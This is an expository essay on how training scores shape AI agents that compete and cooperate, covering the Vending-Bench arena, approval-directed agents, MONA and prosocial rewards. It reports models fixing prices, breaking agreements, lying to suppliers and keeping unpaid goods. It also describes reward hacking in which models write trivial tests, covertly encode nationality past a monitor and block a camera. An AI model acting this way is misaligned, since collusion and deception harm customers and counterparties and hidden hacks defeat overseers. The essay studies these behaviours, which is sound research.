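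Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, returned to some of the earlier behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which it competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could control.

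In separate business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would arise about 10% of the time. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to coordinate. But the rate of coordination in its emails was also more than double Opus 4.8's, so the extra emails don't explain the whole difference.

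Anthropic's automated assessment was more favourable. It rated the misaligned behaviour of Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The two findings could both be right, because price-fixing can become more common while a model's overall rate of misbehaviour stays the same.

### Broken agreements and deceived suppliers

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The models discussed keeping prices up. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Over the contest, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

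Those counts don't rank the models by harm. An agent that breaks a price-fixing agreement exploits its rival, but it also ends an arrangement that was costing customers money. Taking payment for stock and never delivering it exploits the rival without helping anyone else. An agent that keeps every agreement may be helping to fix prices. To interpret the 11 broken agreements, an overseer would need to know what each one promised and who gained when Opus 5 broke it.

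Some press reports also confused Opus 5's solo and competitive scores. Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* present a balance of $11,182 as its result against competitors, but a chart in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms that this was its average when it ran a machine alone. The error makes Opus 5 look like the winner of the contest in which it broke the most agreements, when it came second.

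| Average final balance | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The last three models in the table competed in the September 2026 round of four games, and GPT-6 Sol won three. Andon Labs found no collusion, but all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. xAI's Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not telling suppliers when they sent a shipment twice.

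An overseer who checked only for cartels would have recorded this round as an improvement. The suppliers are also co-players, and money gained by deceiving them counts towards the balance just like money from selling drinks.

### High prices without an agreement

Agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices in repeated simulated markets. The agents soon settled above the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The researchers traced the high prices partly to the agents' efforts to avoid a price war. B stays at $2.00 in the ten-day example for the same reason.

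This kind of coordination is harder for an overseer to find, because the trace contains no agreement. The overseer can hold B's price fixed and check whether A could have earned more by charging less. If B charges $2.00, A would earn $40 more that day by charging $1.90, so staying at $2.00 makes sense only if A expects B to respond to a cut. But A may also have priced badly, as Opus 4.8 did in the Arena when it charged well above its competitors for a Coke and kept the price there after sales had stopped, with notes about "premium positioning". The overseer could tell these cases apart by having B cut its price in a test run and checking whether A responds.

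Like the Arena, these pricing experiments tested finished models. They show that a language model can set high prices with no training on profits, so an overseer who later trains it on profits may be reinforcing an existing tendency.

### Models that know they are in a simulation

A common objection to such tests is that the models can tell the market isn't real, so a model that would fix prices in a simulated market might refuse to do so for a real shop. Andon Labs' posts give this objection some support. In one run, Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because its customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

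Awareness of being in a simulation can also lead a model to behave better. Opus 4.8 turned down a proposal to collude because it was "probably against the rules", and at another point it considered what penalties the simulation might contain. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave ethical reasons for refusing. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in a real business where nobody seems to be checking. Awareness also doesn't explain all of Fable 5's conduct. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation.

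Andon Labs speculates that whether Fable 5 refuses an act depends on how easily others could detect it rather than how much harm it does. The model refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to make it, but it lied in negotiations and colluded on prices. Its earlier training may instead have covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing. One model's behaviour in one family of simulations is not enough to show which explanation is right.

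The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat 9 cartels in 12 runs as a forecast for real shops. It matters less for what models learn from feedback, because developers also train agents in simulated environments. If forming a cartel raises the score there, training makes the model more likely to form one, whatever reasons it writes down. Neither Andon Labs' tests nor El and Zou's experiment shows how much of that behaviour would carry over to real markets.

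### Different behaviour under the same score

The score alone doesn't determine what a model does. In the same five games, Fable 5 proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 joined them and GPT-5.5 refused, although all three had the same goal and the same tools. The difference must come from how their developers trained them, which suggests that training can produce an agent that competes for profit without colluding.

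Comparisons between rounds are less informative because the rivals changed too. A cartel needs at least two willing members, so a model that would accept an offer to collude won't reveal this unless another model makes one. The absence of collusion in September may be due to better models, to no model making the first offer, or to chance. If these three models had a one-in-four chance of colluding in each game, there would still be a 32% chance of no collusion in four games.

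Andon Labs could measure one model's contribution by replacing that model and keeping its two rivals the same. For example, running Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 first with Fable 5 and then with Opus 5.5 would show how many of the cartels depended on Fable 5's invitations. Including a rival that always proposes a cartel would show which models accept.

It is also unclear which behaviour the Arena's score would reinforce if a developer trained on it. Fable 5 started every cartel in its five games and finished behind both rivals, so a comparison of final balances would give its invitations a low score. But the collusion may have earned it money that it then lost through poor buying or stocking. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, and a loss that large can hide a cartel's earnings. Over enough runs, these other gains and losses would average out, as in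 the team settings described earlier, and training could pick up the cartel's effect. But a simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so each additional run requires a lot of compute.

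## Judging actions instead of outcomes

An overseer can rate a vending agent's actions, such as an offer to fix prices, instead of its final balance. The overseer then doesn't have to find the effect of the price fixing in the accounts. In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents around such ratings. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that estimates the rating its human overseer, Hugh, would give each possible action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

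Hugh seldom has to rate anything himself, because Arthur acts on a prediction of what Hugh would say. Arthur can predict the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought, with help from computers and assistants, even if Arthur has to act within a second. Hugh can teach Arthur to make these predictions by giving action feedback on a sample of decisions.

### What the overseer has to predict

When the overseer rates an action instead of its outcome, luck and the co-player's later conduct no longer affect the score. Suppose A keeps to its slot at the loading dock and B keeps to its own half the time. Outcome feedback gives A either 3 or 0, depending on B, but an overseer who knows B's habits rates A's action 1.5 every time. If the overseer gives the rating before learning the outcome, outcome bias can't distort it either.

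In exchange, the overseer has to predict how B will react. Suppose the overseer must approve one of two policies for the next ten rounds, always keeping or always taking, and doesn't know whether B copies A's last move or always keeps. On the earlier totals, keeping earns A 30 deliveries either way, while taking earns 13 if B copies and 40 if B never reacts. If the overseer gives probability p to copying, taking earns on average

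13p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 27p.

This is less than 30 only when p is greater than 10/27 (about 0.37), which is the break-even share of copying partners in the earlier test. Judged only by A's interests, keeping deserves approval only when p is above that threshold.

The overseer's forecast only needs to fall on the right side of the threshold. An overseer who puts p at 0.5 when it is really 0.9 still approves the better policy. But if p is really 0.6 and the overseer puts it at 0.2, the overseer will approve taking because it expects an average of 34.6, when the actual average is 23.8, which is 6.2 less than keeping earns. More ratings from the same overseer will repeat the error. Outcome feedback would eventually correct it, although the results of taking vary so much (40 or 13) that an average over 20 runs would still have a standard error of about 3. Between rounds of training, the overseer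 can get some of this benefit by comparing its forecasts with B's behaviour and revising its estimate of p.

The scale of the ratings matters too. Suppose p is 0.4 and A believes the overseer knows which kind of agent B is. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever policy is better against the real B and 0 to the other, A expects a rating of 0.6 for taking and 0.4 for keeping. A will take, although taking earns only 29.2 on average. In Christiano's example, Arthur would cross a bridge with a 1% chance of collapse if Hugh rated actions this way. Christiano suggests that Hugh should rate actions by what Arthur could have known, and make the ratings reflect how much is at stake.

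### When A's choice is evidence about B's

So far, B has responded to what A does. B's choice can also be correlated with A's when neither affects the other. Suppose the two companies train their dispatch agents from the same base model, and in a single round where both choose at once, B makes the same choice as A 90% of the time. Philosophers disagree about how A should calculate the value of each choice.

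An agent that follows evidential decision theory keeps, because it evaluates each action using ordinary conditional probabilities. If A keeps, B has probably kept too, so keeping is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. If A takes, B has probably taken too, so taking is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3.

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action only by what it causes. A's choice can't change B's, so B keeps with the same probability q whichever action A considers. Taking is then worth 1 more than keeping for any q, as it is when B doesn't react, so an agent that follows this theory takes.

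The classic case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. You can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, then under evidential decision theory taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Under causal decision theory, taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, because your choice can't change its contents.

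In the dock example, the causal calculation holds B's action fixed. The evidential calculation lets B's action vary with A's, treating A's action as evidence about B's rather than as a cause of it. Under both theories, A's action affects B's if B copies it in the next round, because A's action then causes B's.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies what happens when an overseer and an agent may follow different theories. In his causal model, the agent takes an action a. The history of the world, H, includes events that influenced the agent and events that the action influences. The overseer sees the action, may make an observation o of the world, and may have private information e about how to score. The overseer wants some utility U(H) to be high and gives the agent its expected value as a score R. There are two ways to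 calculate it:

evidential score = E[U(H) | e, a, o]

causal score = E[U(H) | e, do(a), o].

The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the action from outside the model. This cuts the action off from its usual causes, such as shared training, so the action gives no information about them. The agent has the same two options when it predicts its score, and can maximise either E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)].

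If A's overseer counts the deliveries before scoring and finds that A made three, A's action adds nothing to the estimate, and both formulas give 3. A's choice then depends on how A predicts the number of deliveries. If the overseer sees only the action, the score depends only on that action and on private information that the action doesn't affect. If A knows that keeping will score 2.7 and taking will score 1.3, it will keep under either theory, so A's choice depends on which formula the overseer uses.

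| What the overseer's estimate rests on | Overseer's theory | Agent's theory | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | Either | Evidential | Keep |
| Deliveries | Either | Causal | Take |
| The action alone | Evidential | Either | Keep |
| The action alone | Causal | Either | Take |

The proof uses the law of total expectation, which implies that the average of the overseer's better-informed estimates equals the agent's less-informed estimate. When the overseer observes the result, this average is E[U(H) | a] for an evidential agent and E[U(H) | do(a)] for a causal agent. When the overseer sees only the action, E[R | a] and E[R | do(a)] are equal, and the overseer's formula determines their value.

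Even an overseer who accepts causal decision theory agrees, after A keeps, that 2.7 is the best estimate of what A earned. But giving A that score would teach it to keep, which the overseer considers the wrong choice. To teach A to take, the overseer has to use the causal formula. If B keeps half the time overall, that formula scores keeping at 1.5, which the overseer knows is too low.

Oesterheld advises an overseer who wants to settle such questions to assign scores before making new observations, though he notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. An overseer who uses both the action and its results should make sure that the agent follows the same theory as the overseer. His result covers a single decision (which can be the choice of a whole policy) and assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. It also assumes that the agent already has beliefs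 about the world, so it doesn't establish which theory an agent will follow after learning by trial and error.

### What value-based learners settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners in environments where results depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. These learners estimate each action's score from experience and more and more often choose the action with the highest estimate.

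One example is a self-driving car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the rest. Other drivers don't know which days are which, so they treat the car the same way on both, and a comparison of the days favours careful driving. But other drivers start cutting in once they know that the company has made all its cars drive carefully. Journeys then take longer than the comparison suggested, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit.

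Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. This means that each action the policy takes is the best one available, given that the agent has that policy. In the dock, suppose B keeps with the same probability q as A because both run the same policy. Keeping then averages 3q and taking 3q + 1, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take, which earns A 1 per round. But A's average over both actions is

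q × 3q + (1 − q)(3q + 1) = 1 + 2q,

which is highest when A always keeps and earns 3. A learner that continues to explore can't settle on that policy, because at every value of q its estimates favour taking. One that stops exploring may get stuck on keeping, since it no longer finds out what taking would earn.

Bell and colleagues tested learning agents on rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose its moves using the agent's own probabilities. The penalty for a loss was ten times the reward for a win. The agents kept rotating among the three moves instead of settling, but the researchers couldn't prove that this would always happen.

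The result depends on whether B's choice correlates with A's actual move or only with A's policy. If B matches A's actual move 90% of the time, whatever A's policy is, then in ordinary experience keeping averages 2.7 and taking averages 1.3, so a value-based learner will learn to keep. If B matches A's policy but not each individual move, the same learner tends towards taking. Outcome feedback can therefore produce the behaviour that either decision theory recommends. Action feedback avoids this dependence if the overseer's ratings don't change with A's policy, because A then learns which action has the higher rating.

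The proofs cover learners that estimate the values of actions. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, to later work.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Even if the overseer rates every action, a policy trained to maximise the sum of the ratings can learn to accept a lower rating now to get higher ratings later, perhaps by weakening the overseer's ability to judge. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score through behaviour the designer wouldn't want, and it is multi-step when it requires at least two steps that work only together.

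Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval or MONA, limits how far ahead training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its own reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA chooses the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ to maximise only

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer may think as far ahead as it likes in making this estimate, but shouldn't base it on what actually happened after the action.

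If B copies A's last move, A earns 3 deliveries in round one by keeping and 4 by taking. An overseer who predicts the copying and assumes that A keeps from then on expects 27 more deliveries after keeping and 24 after taking. The totals are 30 and 28, so A learns to keep.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The proof uses a diagram of what affects what, in which an agent has an incentive to control something only if the agent's action affects it and it affects what the training maximises. MONA doesn't maximise later rewards, so later states don't meet the second condition. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of the current action.

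Outcome feedback over a long period can reward any effective influence on B's learning, including influence nobody foresaw. MONA rewards such influence only if the overseer predicted and valued it.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, and had two steps each. Both methods scored each step in the same way and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

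| Setting | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are trivial to pass | Write better programs, with a lower measured score |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Hide the nationality in the summary and use it | Decide without using nationality |
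| Push one box into a hole on a grid that a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

In the programming task, the overseer checked whether the tests were valid but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to exploit this gap, doing well on its own tests but badly on held-out ones. The researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

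The researchers built the loan task's data so that nationality always indicated the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, but its summaries described the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

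The model still encoded nationality covertly in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it. They suggest that earlier training had already made the model less likely to mention it openly.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for the grid task, based on data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a small neural network. After ordinary training, the network hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, it hacked the reward in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In these runs, MONA's approval came from an ideal overseer that knew the value of each action under the intended behaviour.

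Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. One simple model estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to hacking, and the difference between the two estimates became the approval score. The best run had no hacking but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the hacking back.

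### Co-players in the MONA experiments

None of the three main settings includes a co-player that learns. The closest is a variant of the loan task in which a frozen copy of the model makes the final decision, and Farquhar and colleagues used the result as approval for the summary. Although MONA still optimised only one step, the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality in its decision.

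The frozen copy resembles a B that reacts but doesn't learn. If A's overseer approves messages by running them against a simulated B, A can learn any wording that influences the simulation, even if the overseer doesn't understand why it works. Replaying a run, as C3 does, values a message more accurately than a person's forecast does, but loses the forecast's protection against such wording. Farquhar and colleagues place these methods towards the less safe end of a range. At the safe end, the overseer predicts whether an action would help with a plan that the overseer could carry out. At the other end, the overseer runs the whole task and rewards its result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

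They also built a series of auctions in which two agents learned at the same time. Each agent had a private limit in each auction, and the winner scored its limit minus the price. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half the auctions of an episode, so both could gain by taking turns to win at a very low price. The researchers expected agents trained on whole episodes to discover this, and agents trained with MONA on one auction at a time to keep bidding up to their limits.

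The MONA agents bid up to their limits, but in the end so did the agents given ordinary training. Ordinary training did lead agents to try several ways of coordinating. Some openly shared their limits, while others opened with a bid of 0.0001 when their limit was high and 0.01 when it was low. Their scores rose while they did this, but the coordination never became stable, so the experiment can't show that MONA prevents collusion. Farquhar and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suspect a problem in their learning setup. Heath's follow-up involved only one agent, so it couldn't test for collusion either. The case for using MONA with adaptive co-players still rests on the argument about incentives.

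### Actions that only look good

An overseer who judges actions can approve a bad action that looks good. MONA doesn't prevent this when the agent can mislead the overseer in a single step, as when a chatbot tells a user what the user wants to hear. The problem could be worse with co-players, because the rating depends on the overseer's belief about them, which A can influence. If A attaches an argument that B never reacts, and it lowers the overseer's estimate of p from 0.6 to 0.2, the apparent value of always taking rises from 23.8 to 34.6. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that letting an agent explain its actions makes single-step hacking more likely.

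The MONA paper's main reply is that a single step is often easier to check than a multi-step plan. It recommends keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and combining MONA with methods that help people judge difficult work. This reply seems right for a message to B or a choice of slot. It works less well when steps that are harmless individually cause damage together, though MONA at least doesn't reward the agent for planning such a combination.

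An agent that searches for whatever gets the highest rating may find mistakes in Hugh's ratings. On Arbital, Christiano proposes extending approval to the agent's internal decisions. If Hugh also had to approve of each step of the search, the agent would have no reason to look for those mistakes. But this requires a way to train the internal steps on approval too, and the MONA experiments don't test that.

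Christiano also argues that careless approval tends to produce a careless agent rather than a hostile one. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will act carelessly, and Hugh will soon notice unless he approves of actions that hide the problem. This is less reassuring when the carelessness harms B, because A's overseer may never see the harm.

### Good actions the overseer rejects

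An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker judge limits its decisions. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who rated each move would probably have rejected it.

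Suppose the overseer at the dock considers it spiteful for A to take B's slot because B took A's, and disapproves every time. A then learns always to keep. In the earlier example where B's company retrains B after each run, A gets 30 deliveries over five runs this way, compared with 150 for copying B's last move. Outcome feedback over all five runs would favour copying even if nobody understood why it worked.

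MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score gives the true value of continuing with an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as that expert, because it can improve on each of the expert's choices. If the score gives the true value of continuing with the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. Both proofs assume that the environment responds by fixed rules, so they don't cover a B that learns from A.

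The overseer could also get help from a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders predict what will score well. In the loan task, they might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for AI systems at the time, because reward hacking still did limited harm and developers could usually detect and correct it. They saw more use for MONA where outcome scores are unreliable and even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

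A compromise is to let training look a few steps ahead and leave later effects to the overseer's approval. In the grid task, a longer horizon made up for poor forecasts, but when the horizon was too long, the agent learned to block the camera. At the dock, if B copies A's last move, two rounds are enough to include B's reaction. Keeping now is worth up to 3 + 4 = 7 deliveries over two rounds, because A can still take in the second, while taking now is worth at most 4 + 1 = 5. A would therefore learn to keep even if the overseer didn't forecast B's reaction. The overseer would still have to forecast slower changes, such as what B learns when its company retrains it.

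## Adding the other agents' interests to the score

An overseer who wants A to stop taking B's slot can also include B's deliveries in A's score. The overseer then doesn't have to recognise exploitation in A's actions, because any loss to B lowers A's score.

### The sum of both scores

The simplest version trains A on r_A + r_B, the total of both companies' deliveries:

| A's score | B keeps | B takes |
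|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| **A takes** | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

A scores 2 more by keeping than by taking, whatever B does, so it learns always to keep. But if B's company still scores B on its own deliveries, B scores 4 by taking and 3 by keeping, so it learns always to take. A's company then gets 0 deliveries in each round and B's gets 4, so B now exploits A instead of the other way round. Garcia Segura and colleagues saw the same shift when they considered scoring their ShapeLLM shaper on the sum.

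This happens because the overseer scores each round separately and takes B's move as given. The result changes if the score covers the earlier five runs, in which B's company retrains B after each run:

| A's policy | A's total | B's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Always takes | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Copies B's last move | 150 | 150 | 300 |

Copying gives the highest sum. Always keeping does worse because each time B takes, A loses three deliveries and B gains only one.

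Over five runs, A's own total also favours copying, but it would favour extortion even more. In the earlier extortion example, A copies with probability x and its own score is 4 − x, so A does best by copying just often enough to keep B cooperating. Adding B's 3x gives a sum of 4 + 2x, which is highest when A always copies. The long scoring period gives A a reason to reciprocate, and including B's deliveries removes the incentive to extort. Neither protects A from a B that takes regardless of what A does, because the summed score still rewards A for keeping, with 4 if A keeps and 2 if A takes.

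### How much weight B's score needs

The overseer can give B's deliveries a weight w and train A on r_A + w × r_B. In any round, taking gets A one more delivery and leaves B with three fewer, whatever B does. Taking therefore changes A's score by 1 − 3w, so A always takes if w is below 1/3 and always keeps if w is above 1/3. When the overseer scores single rounds, no weight makes A's best move depend on B's.

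*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* expresses this threshold as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, passing the rest to the others, while all agents still prefer to cooperate. This share is 3/4 at the dock but can be much smaller in larger groups. For example, if a project returns 1.2 for every 1 invested and splits the return equally among n agents, an agent prefers to invest only if it keeps less than 1.2/n of its reward, which is 60% for two agents and 15% for eight. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) finds that some dilemmas with many participants require agents to share almost all their rewards, while others become no harder to resolve as the group grows.

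Another weighted score doesn't use B's deliveries at all. Economists call an agent *homo moralis* if it maximises

(1 − κ) × (its payoff) + κ × (its payoff if the other agent acted as it does).

At the dock, this makes A keep if κ is above 1/3. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses the idea to generate training examples for GPT-4o in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. A's overseer could calculate this score from A's payoffs alone, but in single rounds the score also makes A keep even if B always takes.

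### Prosocial learners in Stag Hunts

Giving weight to B's payoff can raise A's payoff when the two agents mainly need to coordinate. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained agents on (1 − α)r_A + αr_B and compared selfish agents (α = 0) with prosocial ones (α = 0.5). In their basic game, two agents that hunt a stag together get 2 each, and an agent that forages gets 1. An agent that hunts alone gets a lower payoff, which they varied.

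If hunting alone pays −2, a selfish A hunts only if it expects B to hunt at least 75% of the time. A prosocial A also counts the harm to B when B hunts alone, which lowers the threshold to 37.5%. Because A then hunts more readily, a B that learns from experience has more reason to hunt too. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that for a broad class of learners, raising either agent's α widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting.

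In the two-player experiments, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. With five agents, one prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted, but one had little influence when all the agents were connected to each other. In a game where the lowest effort by any player determined the result, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

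The researchers also tried grid games with raw images as input. Making a single agent prosocial helped in a game where players had to wait for plants to ripen, but made little difference in a version of the Stag Hunt where the stag chased the nearest agent. The chased agent usually touched the stag before its partner arrived, so it learned to avoid the stag.

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a selfish score is better if the partner doesn't adapt enough to learn to hunt. They also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma such as the one at the dock. When A barely affects the other agents, adding their payoffs to its score can also slow learning, as a shared team score does.

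### Penalties for inequality

The overseer can instead penalise differences between the agents' scores. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula from behavioural economics:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where N is the number of agents and each sum runs over the other agents j. The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others, and the β term penalises it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt.

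At the dock, if B keeps, A scores 3 for keeping and 4 − 4β for taking, so any β above 1/4 makes A keep. If B takes, A scores −4α for keeping and 1 for taking, so A takes. Unlike a weight on B's deliveries, the penalty makes A's best move match B's even within a single round. But with β = 0.5, A keeps only if it expects B to keep more than half the time when α = 0, or more than five sixths of the time when α = 1. Two agents that distrust each other can therefore still both take.

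Hughes and colleagues based the penalties on recent rewards and tested groups of five agents in two games. One was Cleanup, the river-cleaning game described earlier. The other was Harvest, in which apples grow back only if agents leave enough of them on the trees. Agents could also fine one another, which took 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target.

When all five agents had the guilt penalty in Cleanup, two of them consistently cleaned the river and the group earned much more than ordinary learners. The envy penalty didn't help there. In Harvest, one agent with the envy penalty was enough to make the group harvest sustainably because it fined agents that took too many apples, although the group lost a large part of its earnings to fines. Both effects disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt and envy penalties. These penalties seem to work by giving agents immediate feedback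 on behaviour that does its harm much later.

Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". Envy can lead agents to harm others for no gain. In a separate test, envious agents pressed a button that only removed a richer player's apples. At the dock, if A is well behind B, it would give up one delivery to make B lose three whenever α is above 1/2.

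### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, compared several such scores using gemma-2-2b-it, the small model in the ShapeLLM experiments. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the dock and saw only each player's last move. The researchers trained it for 1,000 episodes with each reward, using five random seeds. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, the results were:

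| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff | To defect |
| The sum of both payoffs | To cooperate |
| −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated | Almost never to break this norm, and usually to cooperate |
| Its own payoff and the −3 penalty | To avoid breaking the norm, while cooperating about half the time |

The first result is surprising because cooperation earns more than defection against tit-for-tat over a long game. The training probably credited each move with little more than its immediate payoff, which would favour defection, as round-by-round scoring does at the dock.

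The combination of payoff and penalty is the most useful for A's overseer. Taking gains A one delivery whatever B did last, but it incurs a penalty of 3 if B kept. A therefore learns to copy B's last move, even if the overseer scores each round separately and knows nothing about B's payoff. The model's 50% cooperation fits this explanation, since two copiers that start from random moves cooperate half the time on average. They can also get stuck in mutual defection, so the overseer would want A to start by keeping and perhaps to keep occasionally after B has taken.

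Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral rewards could change a model that had already learned to defect. They trained the model on its own payoff for the first half of training, then on the sum or the norm for the second half. It cooperated less during training than a model trained only on the moral reward, but the two played similarly in later tests.

The models then played four other games, with new labels for the moves, against an opponent that played at random. The model trained on the norm almost never defected against a cooperator, and usually defected after the opponent did. The model trained on the sum cooperated almost regardless of the opponent or the payoffs, even in a game where mutual defection gave each player 4 and mutual cooperation gave each player 1. It had apparently learned to choose the cooperative move instead of the move with the highest total.

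The models also relied on superficial features of the prompt. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original labels, the selfish model kept choosing its usual label and so appeared cooperative. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too similar to show that the moral rules generalise. That criticism seems right, given the result with swapped labels.

*Social Priors* (2026) uses a richer setting than earlier experiments to study how descriptions of AI users affect cooperation, so it tests cooperative dispositions rather than a payoff score. Groups of five models trained to be prosocial kept a shared fishery going for all 12 months in 6 of 15 runs. They lasted 9.3 months on average, substantially longer than antisocial groups, but prosocial training often wasn't enough to manage the fish stock. When one prosocial model joined a stable group of other models,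 the group reached month 12 in 14 of 15 runs. An antisocial model in the same position kept catching more than its peers as the stock ran down. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could make models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

### Contracts between agents

Changing A's values protects B only if A's company agrees to the change. *CoopEval* (2026) raises this objection to moral training in general, because such training depends on ethically minded users or developers. The paper instead tests changes to the game, including mediation, in which agents can let a third party choose for them.

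Contracts also don't change the agents' values. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose payments that depend on what the agents do, and the contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. At the dock, A could propose that whoever takes must pay the other 1.5 deliveries. If both take, the payments cancel out.

| | B keeps | B takes |
|---|---|---|
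| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **A takes** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now does better by keeping, whatever the other does. Any fine above 1 has this effect. Without the contract both would take and earn 1 each, so two selfish agents have a reason to sign. A is also safer than it would be with a score that includes B's deliveries, because B has to compensate A if B takes.

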